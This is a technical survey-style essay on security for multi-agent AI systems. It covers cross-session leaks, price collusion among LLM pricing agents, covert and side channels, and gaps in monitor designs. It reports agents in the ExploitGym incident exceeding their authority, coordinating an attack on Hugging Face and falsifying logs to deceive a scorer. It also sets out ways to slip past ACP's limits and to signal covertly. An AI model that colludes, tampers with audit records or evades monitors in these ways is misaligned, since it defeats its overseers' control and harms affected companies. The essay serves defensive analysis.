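Most of these controls need a common record of what the agents have done. Muruaga's monitor keeps this record for only one session, so an agent can read confidential data in one session and send it out in another. Of the 24 attack variants Muruaga tested, this was the only one the monitor allowed. The attack works only if something carries the data between sessions, such as a file, a long-term memory or another agent.

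A permanent record would help, but restrictions would accumulate. If an agent that read payroll records in January could never again post to suppliers, the company would soon run out of agents that could post. Tracking the data itself is more practical, because a restriction then applies only when payroll information reaches the later session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave this kind of tracking across sessions and memories to future work, along with delegation between agents that different organisations run.

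When agents belong to different organisations, there is also the problem that neither side controls the other's monitor. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) considers companies that exchange data under an agreement. In its design, the data's owner limits what the other company's sub-agents may obtain, and the owner's policy system refuses requests that exceed the limit. But a sub-agent can still learn the data from its parent, which already has it. The paper therefore claims least privilege and auditability for its design, but not confinement.

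The invoice company is in the same position with its suppliers. It can give each supplier's agent only that supplier's balance, but it cannot stop two of those agents from comparing what they received. It can forbid this by contract and investigate afterwards. When information would be harmful if combined, it is safer to decide what to release as if all the suppliers were one recipient.

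## What has been observed when AI agents coordinate

Agents can act together without exchanging private information. Suppose five of the invoice company's suppliers use AI agents to quote prices, and all five agents raise their quotes by 4% in the same week. The agents may be copies of one model that reacted alike to the same news about material costs. Each may have followed the prices the others published. Or they may have agreed on the rise in messages their owners didn't know about. Every quote is within the range its owner allows, so a permission check passes all five whichever explanation is true.

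Researchers disagree about which of these to call collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses the word whenever autonomous agents cooperate in an undesired way. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) avoids the related term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law. For a company that wants to prevent the price rise, the cause matters more than the name, because a measure such as blocking messages has no effect on agents that merely react in the same way.

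### Telling the explanations apart

In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend removing the connection between agents and checking whether the effect remains. The table below applies this test to the suppliers' agents and gives the expected change in the agreement between their prices if only one explanation applied.

| Explanation | Hide the agents' prices from one another | Block their messages | Run them on different models |
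|---|---|---|---|
| Copies react alike | no change | no change | agreement weakens |
| Tacit adjustment | agreement weakens | no change | agreement may continue |
| Secret messages | agreement may continue | agreement weakens | agreement may continue |

Real results are harder to interpret because more than one explanation can apply at once and each change to the setup has other effects. For example, hiding rivals' prices from an agent also leaves it with less information about the market, and that alone may change the price it sets.

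In simulated markets run by Bichler and colleagues, two copies of the same pricing algorithm kept prices high, probably just because they reacted alike. Buyers always chose the cheapest seller, so competition should have pushed prices down almost to cost. The algorithm, UCB, is a simple learning rule that favours prices that have earned high profits or that it has rarely tried. It uses no language model and learns only from its own profit. When two copies competed for ten million periods, prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest price allowed. A likely reason is that the copies tended to try the same prices at the same time, so neither learned how much it could gain by undercutting the other. In 20 of the 21 markets without UCB, prices ended near the competitive level.

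### Agents that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the best-known experiment with language models. Two simulated firms sold similar products for 300 periods, and a separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price. The agents could not send messages. Each agent saw its own sales and profit, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and stay under a price ceiling, which was well above the prices discussed here. It was not told to cooperate or that its rival was a computer.

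If a firm charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, the firm sells

*q* = 100 *e*^((2 − *p*)/0.25) / (*e*^((2 − *p*)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *r*)/0.25) + 1)

units. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the profit is (*p* − 1)*q*. The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, is 1.47 and gives each firm a profit of about 22. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. Two rivals should find that price hard to maintain. By this formula, a firm that cut its price to 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would earn about 41 in that period, and the rival would earn only 20.

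Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In one prompt, they told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded the agents that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the reminder about lower prices. They were considerably higher with the emphasis on profitability, sometimes above 1.92, and total profits came close to what a single owner would earn.

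The design rules out private messages, but the agents were copies of one model, so they could have arrived at high prices without adjusting to each other. One piece of evidence that they did adjust is that an agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less. The effect was small. With the profitability prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price in the next period was about 0.01 lower. The effect was even smaller with the other prompt.

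Comparing opponents gives more convincing evidence. Agents with the profitability prompt charged less against an agent with the other prompt than against a copy of themselves. Since their model and instructions were the same in both cases, they must have been responding to the rival's behaviour or its effect on their sales.

The agents' notes suggest that one of their motives was to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues tested this by returning finished runs to an earlier period, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting the agent choose its price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive price and the single-owner price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which may account for part of the effect.

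Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one firm had a better product, and when the prompt told agents to prefer early profits. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the profitability prompt on GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, so newer models do not necessarily compete harder. Agents can also avoid competition by dividing the market between them, as agents that sold several goods did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

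### Conditions that weaken high prices

In these experiments, the agents mostly had the same model, aims and information, which real competitors may not share. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied these conditions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
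|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simple learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A patient agent and the same program, no longer learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
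| Five patient agents | 3% |

The result for unequal data supports tacit adjustment as the explanation, because an agent that sees less of its rival's past prices is less able to follow them or to punish a price cut. But differences between sellers do not reliably prevent high prices. When a larger model faced a smaller one, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller also raised prices.

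*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat the experiment by Fish and colleagues and found weaker results. With the profitability prompt, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the single-owner level in only about 5%. With the other prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. Within a run, the two agents usually charged similar prices, even when those prices were low.

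Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Deducting the damages a court might be expected to award brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect. A company that runs a single pricing agent can use only the warning, which was the weakest of the three.

A company can also change how its agent sets prices. In tests by Bichler and colleagues, agents that chose a new price every period from a full record of past prices could keep prices high. Agents that worked from a summary and revised their pricing plan only every 25 periods moved towards the competitive level when they competed against copies of themselves. The second method also requires far fewer calls to the model. But when the two kinds of agent competed with each other, prices could stay above cost even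 if one of them could not see its rival's prices.

A price cap would work only if the company knew roughly what the competitive price was. A cap of 1.60 would have prevented most of the overpricing in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, but it would also block price increases justified by higher costs.

All these markets were simulations. Keppo and colleagues note that companies started using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist. The agents might coordinate more readily if they could communicate with each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a business in a test by Andon Labs, proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked.

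### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of communication between agents occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into target programs through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, and some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and two of its employees wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research.

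About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

Part of this behaviour has a common cause. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which gave them the same reason to look for a way to cheat. Their aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and METR concluded that this was also the main motive for the attack.

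The agents gave one another assignments, which copies that merely reacted alike would not have done. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator, often through other agents. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would produce information for the others. Agents assigned as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

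METR believes the group reached some milestones that single agents could not have, but acknowledges that this is hard to establish without further experiments. During the period METR examined, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. They duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Their stated reasons were that it would help the group's research and that they wanted to help their peers. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers, but METR did not investigate this.

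These agents exceeded their authority both when they used the board and when they took part in the attack. The incident therefore shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale, but not that they do so when a working permission check limits them to the access they were granted. It also involved one main model, and the test conditions gave many agents a strong reason to cheat, so it is of little use for estimating how often ordinary business agents would behave this way.

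### Where the evidence is strong and where it is sparse

Yang and colleagues sort the attacks in their survey into eight recurring paths. They count a work as primary evidence if it had passed peer review or received at least 10 citations. By that standard, the path with the most support is malicious coordination and manipulation of group decisions, with 13 works. The spread of harmful influence from agent to agent and leaks between agents have 11 each, and misuse of delegated authority has 10.

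In the 13 works on coordination, an attacker already controls one or more of the agents. The works therefore show what planted or compromised agents can do, but not how often honest agents start to coordinate by themselves.

Yang and colleagues call the evidence sparse both for peers gradually redirecting an agent's goals and for interference through shared resources, for which they list only one work with direct evidence. They also found few controlled studies of timing and network side channels between agents. Overload and timing leaks are thus among the least studied threats in groups of agents, and limiting an agent's authority does little to prevent them.

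### What audit trails can establish

METR could not have traced the assignments without logs that connected messages to the agents that wrote them. It picked 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The agents also tampered with these logs. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. An audit can therefore give agents a reason to falsify evidence, so the component that keeps the log should be one they cannot tamper with, like a reference monitor.

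Reading the logs is expensive. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and METR used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI in six days. Even so, it had to leave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and it found errors in their work. A central log also lets anyone who can read it see confidential data from every agent.

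Complete logs may still contain no sign of an agreement. In the main pricing experiment, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so a search for the phrase would have missed almost all of what they wrote. Asking the model is no better. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. Models may also be able to hide messages in ordinary text. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn that such coordination can look harmless even to someone who sees every message.

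### Statistical tests and false alarms

A statistical test can look for coordination in what agents do instead of what they write. The simplest version compares how often two agents make the same choice with how often they would by chance. Its weakness is that copies of the same model often agree without coordinating.

If two suppliers' agents each chose one of ten prices every day, independently and with equal probability, they would choose the same price on about two days in 20, and on six or more only about 1% of the time. An investigator might therefore treat six or more matches in 20 days as suspicious. But if both agents run on the same model, and it picks one particular price 60% of the time, they will match on about 38% of days even though they still choose independently. The investigator would then wrongly suspect 83% of such pairs.

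Even a correctly calibrated test for covert coordination between pairs of agents produces many false alarms when there are many agents. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs. If only one pair is coordinating and the test wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 12 pairs by mistake. Even if it also catches the coordinating pair, that pair will be one of about 13 flagged. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases.

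Other simple measures have similar problems. A test for high prices would flag the two copies of UCB, which never used each other's prices. A test for prices that move together would flag many of Garra's runs in which prices were close to the competitive level. Fish and colleagues' regression, which measures how an agent responds to its rival's last price, comes closer to detecting tacit adjustment. But an honest seller may also follow a rival's increase, for instance because the increase suggests that costs have risen.

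A better baseline is how often the same agents agree when they cannot influence each other. A company that owns the agents can replay their tasks with the messages blocked, or with the other agents' actions replaced by unrelated ones, and measure how much agreement remains. This takes at least one extra run per case. The replay can also miss a signal that depends on conditions it does not reproduce, such as the load on a shared provider.

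The invoice company cannot replay its suppliers' agents, but it can control what they learn about one another. It could ask for sealed quotes and keep the winning price secret, which may be as important as sealing the quotes. Fish and colleagues also tested repeated auctions in which two agents bid without seeing each other's current bid, but learned afterwards what bid would have been enough to win. Competition should have reduced their profits almost to zero. The agents made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt emphasised the benefit of low bids, compared with 0.6% when it emphasised winning. Keeping the winning price secret also has a drawback for the company, because an honest supplier that doesn't know the price cannot tell how much it would have to lower its next quote.

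## How capability designs state the threats they leave out

*Paradigm Regained* argues that programs can affect each other only along permitted paths. In a footnote, Miller and Shapiro say that they ignore covert and side channels because they examine models of computer systems, not implementations. They ask the reader to assume the word "overt" throughout the paper unless they note otherwise. So when they argue that a capability system can confine an untrusted program, they mean that the program cannot leak data by sending messages. It could still leak data by changing the load on the machine, as in Lampson's example.

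Recent designs for AI agents also leave some threats out. Their developers do not always say which ones, which makes it hard for a company to know what other protection it needs.

### Proofs that leave out time

In Miller and Shapiro's model, an object's code runs only in response to a message. How long the code takes to run has no effect in the model, although another program on a real machine might be able to measure it.

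In *A Taxonomy of Security Issues for understanding language-based security and modularity*, an essay for the software company Agoric, Miller explains when it is safe to ignore such channels. The essay treats availability and confidentiality separately from integrity, the property that nothing bad, such as a theft of money, happens.

Miller considers the exclusion sound for integrity. A correct program may leak secrets through its timing, but it acts only on information that arrives through channels its programming language specifies. For example, programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, cannot keep secrets but provide strong integrity. The discovery of Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that leak data through timing, did little to weaken Ethereum's security.

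Excluding differences in timing from the analysis is unsound for confidentiality, because secrets can leak through them. Availability also needs a separate defence, because any program can block all the others in the same thread of execution with an infinite loop. Miller therefore regards a separate process, or something similar, as the smallest unit whose availability anyone can defend.

The argument about integrity is weaker for agents than for programs written in one language. In a memory-safe language, a program can't access an object just by knowing its location in memory, but agents' tokens often depend on secret signing keys. If a side channel reveals such a key, an attacker can sign requests as that agent, so the loss of confidentiality leads to a loss of integrity. A developer who excludes side channels from the threat model therefore has to explain what keeps the keys secret.

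For some programs, Miller proposes taking away the receiver's clock instead of ignoring timing. Secure EcmaScript, a restricted form of JavaScript, can run a library without giving it any way to measure time, so the library cannot read timing signals from another program. This works for code that receives all its input at the start, such as a parser. Miller concedes that most applications need contact with users or networks, and that developers cannot practically cut such applications off from timing channels.

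The invoice company could apply this idea inside its own system by giving the poster agent no clock and removing timestamps from its messages. The reader agent would then find it much harder to signal to the poster through delays, though the order in which messages arrive might still serve as a crude clock. The suppliers have their own clocks, so this would not affect the delays they can observe.

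seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that controls access through capabilities. In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for its 8,830 lines of C code. They assumed that the compiler, hardware, boot code and assembly code were correct. The proof does not cover timing channels, so two programs that are isolated according to the proof might still communicate through their effects on the processor's cache. This exclusion is understandable because the C language does not define how long an instruction takes.

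### Grading covert channels by speed

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, instead required developers seeking one of the higher ratings to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. Its guidelines classed a rate above 100 bits a second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. They treated channels below one bit a second as acceptable in most settings. They also recommended that systems be able to audit the use of channels that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

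The times in this table are calculated from those rates. They assume that a page has 2,000 characters of eight bits each.

| Rate | Orange Book guideline | Time to leak a 128-bit key | Time to leak a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | high above this rate | 1.3 seconds | under 3 minutes |
| 1 bit a second | acceptable in most settings below this rate | about 2 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | should be auditable above this rate | 21 minutes | 44 hours |
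| 191 bits an hour | below all three thresholds | 40 minutes | 84 hours |

The last row shows the agent from the earlier example that signals through noisy delays. The thresholds are reasonable for protecting long documents but offer little protection for keys. A limit on each channel also doesn't cap the total that many agents can send. A thousand agents each sending 191 bits an hour would send about 53 bits a second.

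The Orange Book's requirement to find each covert channel and give its rate is more useful than its thresholds. A company that disagrees with the thresholds can still use the rate to judge whether its own secrets are safe.

### Five agent designs compared

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a trusted broker that holds an agent's passwords and keys. When the agent asks for a specific action, such as a request to one web address, the broker adds the credential and carries out the action. The agent never sees the credential, so it cannot pass it to anyone. When prompts asked agents to reveal a web service's key, two comparison systems leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. The tests are less informative about misuse of credentials, because the comparison systems never used one for an unauthorised purpose either.

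*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a monitor, ACP, that gives each request a risk score based on the type of action, the resource and the agent's recent history. ACP approves requests with low scores, refuses those with high scores and refers the rest to a person.

The table compares these two designs with three from earlier sections. "Reduced" means the design includes a control that limits the threat, and "excluded" means its developers state they do not address the threat.

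| Design | Side and covert channels | Availability | Collusion between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | not mentioned | costly token policies reduced; total spending excluded | partly detectable; collusion within grants excluded |
| CapSeal | excluded below the level of events the broker can see | reduced by quotas and rate limits | not mentioned |
| ACP | side channels excluded | reduced by rate limits for each agent | reduced by limits for each agent; collusion between institutions traceable |
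| PerMIT | reduced for quotas and errors visible to the agent | reduced for false rejections in shared memory | reduced if the attacker has a limited number of identities |
| AgenticOS | reduced, without a figure | not mentioned as a threat | not mentioned |

None of these developers claims to prevent any of the three threats completely. The table omits some differences between the designs. An exclusion can be narrower than it looks, and a design can include a useful control even if its developers did not analyze the threat.

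In CapSeal, Jin and colleagues exclude side channels "below the abstraction level of broker-visible protocol events", which would include processor cache timing. The broker can see when an agent makes a request, so this exclusion does not cover a signal in the timing of permitted requests. The security goals do not cover it either. Jin and colleagues also exclude isolation between several customers of one broker, which leaves out signals through shared quotas and queues.

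AgenticOS counts each agent's use of resources against a budget, which would probably help against overload. But Zhao and colleagues do not list denial of service among the threats, so they do not analyze whether these budgets are enough. They treat covert channels much more thoroughly. Besides their controls on messages, they propose dividing processor time into fixed slices, which makes it harder for agents to signal through scheduling. However, agents may request functions that report the time and their remaining budget. A receiving agent could use these functions to read timing and budget signals, so a careful company would withhold them from agents that don't need them.

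### Exclusions inside a theorem's assumptions

A reader may need to check a theorem's assumptions to find what it leaves out. Jiang and colleagues prove that untrusted text in PerMIT's memory can influence an agent only through what the user sees when asked for a decision. If two runs have the same user input, displays and decisions, the agent must behave the same way in both, even if the untrusted text differs.

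The theorem also assumes that both runs follow the same schedule. If a poisoned text slowed a memory search so much that another step finished first, the two schedules would differ and the theorem would not apply, even if the user saw the same displays. A company that wanted protection against this would need some other way to keep the schedule fixed.

PerMIT's protection against collusion depends on the assumption that an attacker can control only a limited number of identities over the system's lifetime. Users can share memory entries, and an entry becomes available to everyone without further checks once enough users have endorsed it. Each identity can endorse an entry only once. Jiang and colleagues calculate the risk from an attacker under these limits.

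They also consider attackers who reject useful entries to make them unavailable. A single rejection stops an entry's promotion and sends the dispute to a panel of later users, who can still use the entry if they confirm it themselves. The attacker can therefore cause delay and extra work, but needs enough votes on the panel to remove the entry.

These limits are only as reliable as the control over new identities. If a shared memory accepted the identities that AIP's orchestrators can generate for temporary agents, an attacker could create as many endorsers as it needed. Whoever issues identities is therefore responsible for part of the protection against collusion, even if they don't know about PerMIT.

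### What AIP's perfect score covers

Prakash's threat model for AIP is one of the clearest accounts of what a design for agents leaves out. It lists seven adversaries and separates what AIP prevents, what someone could detect and what risks remain.

| Adversary | Prevented | Detectable | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that tries to widen its grant | the wider token fails verification | – | misuse within the grant |
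| Attacker who takes over an agent's web domain | – | a forged identity document has an invalid signature | theft of the private key |
| Attacker who reuses a captured token | use after expiry | – | use before expiry |
| Dishonest verifier | – | through conformance tests | checks that the verifier skips |
| Agent that reports false results | – | the signature shows who made the claim | invented results |
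| Colluding agents | – | through the audit trail | collusion within their grants |
| Attacker who submits costly policies | limits on the types of rule | a cap on iterations | new ways to exploit the evaluator |

AIP prevents some attacks by three of these adversaries, and every row has an entry in the last column. The headline result, that AIP rejected all 600 attacks, gives a very different impression. Ordinary signed web tokens rejected 400 of the same attacks, and a system without signatures rejected none.

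The two results are compatible because all 600 attacks broke one of AIP's rules. None of the six attack types involved two agents staying within their grants and combining the results. AIP would accept requests from such agents by design. If Prakash had included 100 of these requests as a seventh type, the rejection rate would have been about 86%.

The audit trail is of limited use against collusion. A delegation chain records who delegated to whom, but not ordinary messages between agents. If the reader agent and the poster agent received their tokens separately, their chains might not show that one had sent the other a balance. An agent can also write a final record of its own work, but that record identifies the result only by a hash, a short code computed from the data. An investigator would need another copy of the result to learn what it contained.

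Prakash leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents and relies on the network connection to protect against reuse of unexpired tokens. But Prakash places collusion within grants outside the threat model without saying who should deal with it.

### A limit that grows with the number of agents

Fernandez goes further than Prakash by measuring what coordinated agents can do. In one test, a single agent sent 500 identical requests for a money transfer, each acceptable by itself. A version of ACP without memory approved all 500, while ACP with memory approved two, referred eight to a person and blocked the other 490.

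Because ACP keeps a separate history for each agent, *N* agents can obtain 2*N* approvals before it starts to refer or refuse their requests. Fernandez found exactly this total in every configuration tested, and concludes that coordination cannot make the number of approved actions grow faster than the number of agents. This is correct, but it gives little reassurance if an attacker controls the number of agents, since a thousand agents could make 2,000 transfers.

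The limit also applies to a burst of requests, not to a whole day. Under the printed rules, ACP adds points for repetition when an agent makes three similar requests within five minutes. An agent that repeatedly made two transfers and then waited slightly longer than five minutes would avoid those points. If nothing else raised its score, it could make more than 570 transfers a day. This figure is calculated from the rules, and Fernandez does not report testing this strategy.

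Another of Fernandez's warnings overstates the danger. In a test, 1,000 agents each made ten high-risk requests, and ACP denied 3,000 of these and automatically blocked the other 7,000. Fernandez writes that an attacker could execute up to 3,000 high-risk actions this way, but none of the 10,000 requests succeeded. Requests with scores low enough for immediate approval are the greater danger.

Fernandez states that ACP does not detect coordination between agents, and suggests counting requests by the resource they affect. The total would then not depend on the number of agents, as long as they all used the same resource. The invoice company could similarly limit payments to each recipient.

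### Reasons for leaving threats out

Every proof has to limit what it covers. Miller points out that a proof about timing would have to cover how each machine carries out each operation, and a new processor could require a new proof. If developers had to cover timing before they could claim anything, they would probably never finish a proof that a child token cannot exceed its parent's limits. That proof is still useful to a company that has to handle timing separately.

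Another component can often handle an excluded threat better. A token verifier handles one call at a time and may have no information about the provider's queue or what suppliers can observe. The provider can count all the calls it receives, and a gateway can delay or pad outgoing messages. Niyikiza's IETF draft follows this approach by leaving overload to rate limits and monitoring.

A design that tries to cover more threats can create new problems. ACP originally counted all of an agent's requests together. In one test, eleven harmless reads of public data raised the score of the agent's next money transfer from 50 to 70, so ACP refused a transfer that it would otherwise have referred to a person. A defence against abuse had made a legitimate service less available. Fernandez fixed this by counting requests separately for each combination of action and resource.

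### Reasons against

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro ignore side channels because they are studying models, in which computation takes no time. That reason does not apply to most of these designs. AIP, CapSeal and ACP all have working implementations, and their developers report how long operations take. Fernandez cites *Paradigm Regained* as a foundation for ACP's tokens, but ACP takes about 78 nanoseconds to refuse an agent it has temporarily blocked and 739 to 832 nanoseconds for a full evaluation. An attacker probably could not measure this difference across a network, but response time still depends on an agent's history, and ACP's security model leaves out this dependence.

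Exclusions are also easy to miss. As mitigation for information disclosure, Fernandez's main table of threats lists tokens that reveal only what is necessary and encryption that protects the connection. The statement that ACP does not address side channels comes much later, in a list of limitations. A manager who read only the table could reasonably conclude that ACP had dealt with leaks.

The word "bounded" can mislead in the same way. A limit of two approvals per agent does not limit the total unless the number of agents is also limited. AgenticOS aims to reduce covert channels to a rate that is "difficult to exploit in practice", but without a number a company cannot tell whether the rate is low enough to protect a short key or only a long document.

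The most serious objection is that nobody may be responsible for the excluded threats. Suppose the invoice company used AIP for delegation, CapSeal for credentials and ACP for approving requests. They seem to complement each other, but none addresses signals in the timing of permitted calls. Prakash does not mention side channels in the AIP paper, Jin and colleagues exclude only those CapSeal's broker cannot see, and Fernandez excludes them from ACP altogether. With all three in place, the company would still have the original leak. A gateway like the one Zhao and colleagues propose in AgenticOS could help, but AgenticOS is so far only a concept.

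These objections still allow a design to leave out some threats, but a company can't tell from a statement such as "side channels are out of scope" how large the remaining risk is or what to do about it.

### What a useful exclusion contains

A useful exclusion would name the channel or type of misuse and give an upper limit on the damage. It would also state the assumption behind that limit and the layer responsible for enforcing it. The following statements for the invoice company use limits from earlier examples.

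| Excluded threat | Upper limit | Assumption | Responsible layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent signals to suppliers through the choice and presence of status notes | 2.3 bits a day | at most one note a day, at a fixed time, using one of four permitted words | the gateway that publishes the notes |
| Ten payment agents pay the same recipient | 10,000 a day | each agent can pay 1,000 a day, and only the company can create payment agents | the payment service |
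| A hundred agents overload the metered provider | 1,000 calls an hour | each agent can make ten calls an hour, and none can create helpers with new budgets | the provider's rate limiter |

The company can decide whether to accept each limit. It might accept 2.3 bits a day but not 10,000 in unreviewed payments, and ask the payment service to add a limit per recipient. It can also check the assumptions behind the limits. For example, the second limit would no longer hold if payment agents could create other payment agents.

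The limit on an excluded threat is sometimes too high to be reassuring. If the poster agent could write 256 characters of free text, each note could carry up to 2,048 bits at eight bits per character, enough for 16 keys of 128 bits. Stating the figure is still useful because the company can see from it that controlling the timing of notes will achieve little until their wording is also restricted.

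Naming a responsible layer helps only if the people who run that layer have accepted the task. AIP's developer can make the software that runs the agents responsible for limiting total spending, but that software may have no spending counter. Before relying on this, the company should test it, for example by having several agents with valid tokens try to exceed the limit together.

The company also has to recalculate the limits when it changes the system. If the gateway began publishing once a minute instead of once a day, the first limit would be 1,440 times as high, even though every token and permission check stayed the same.
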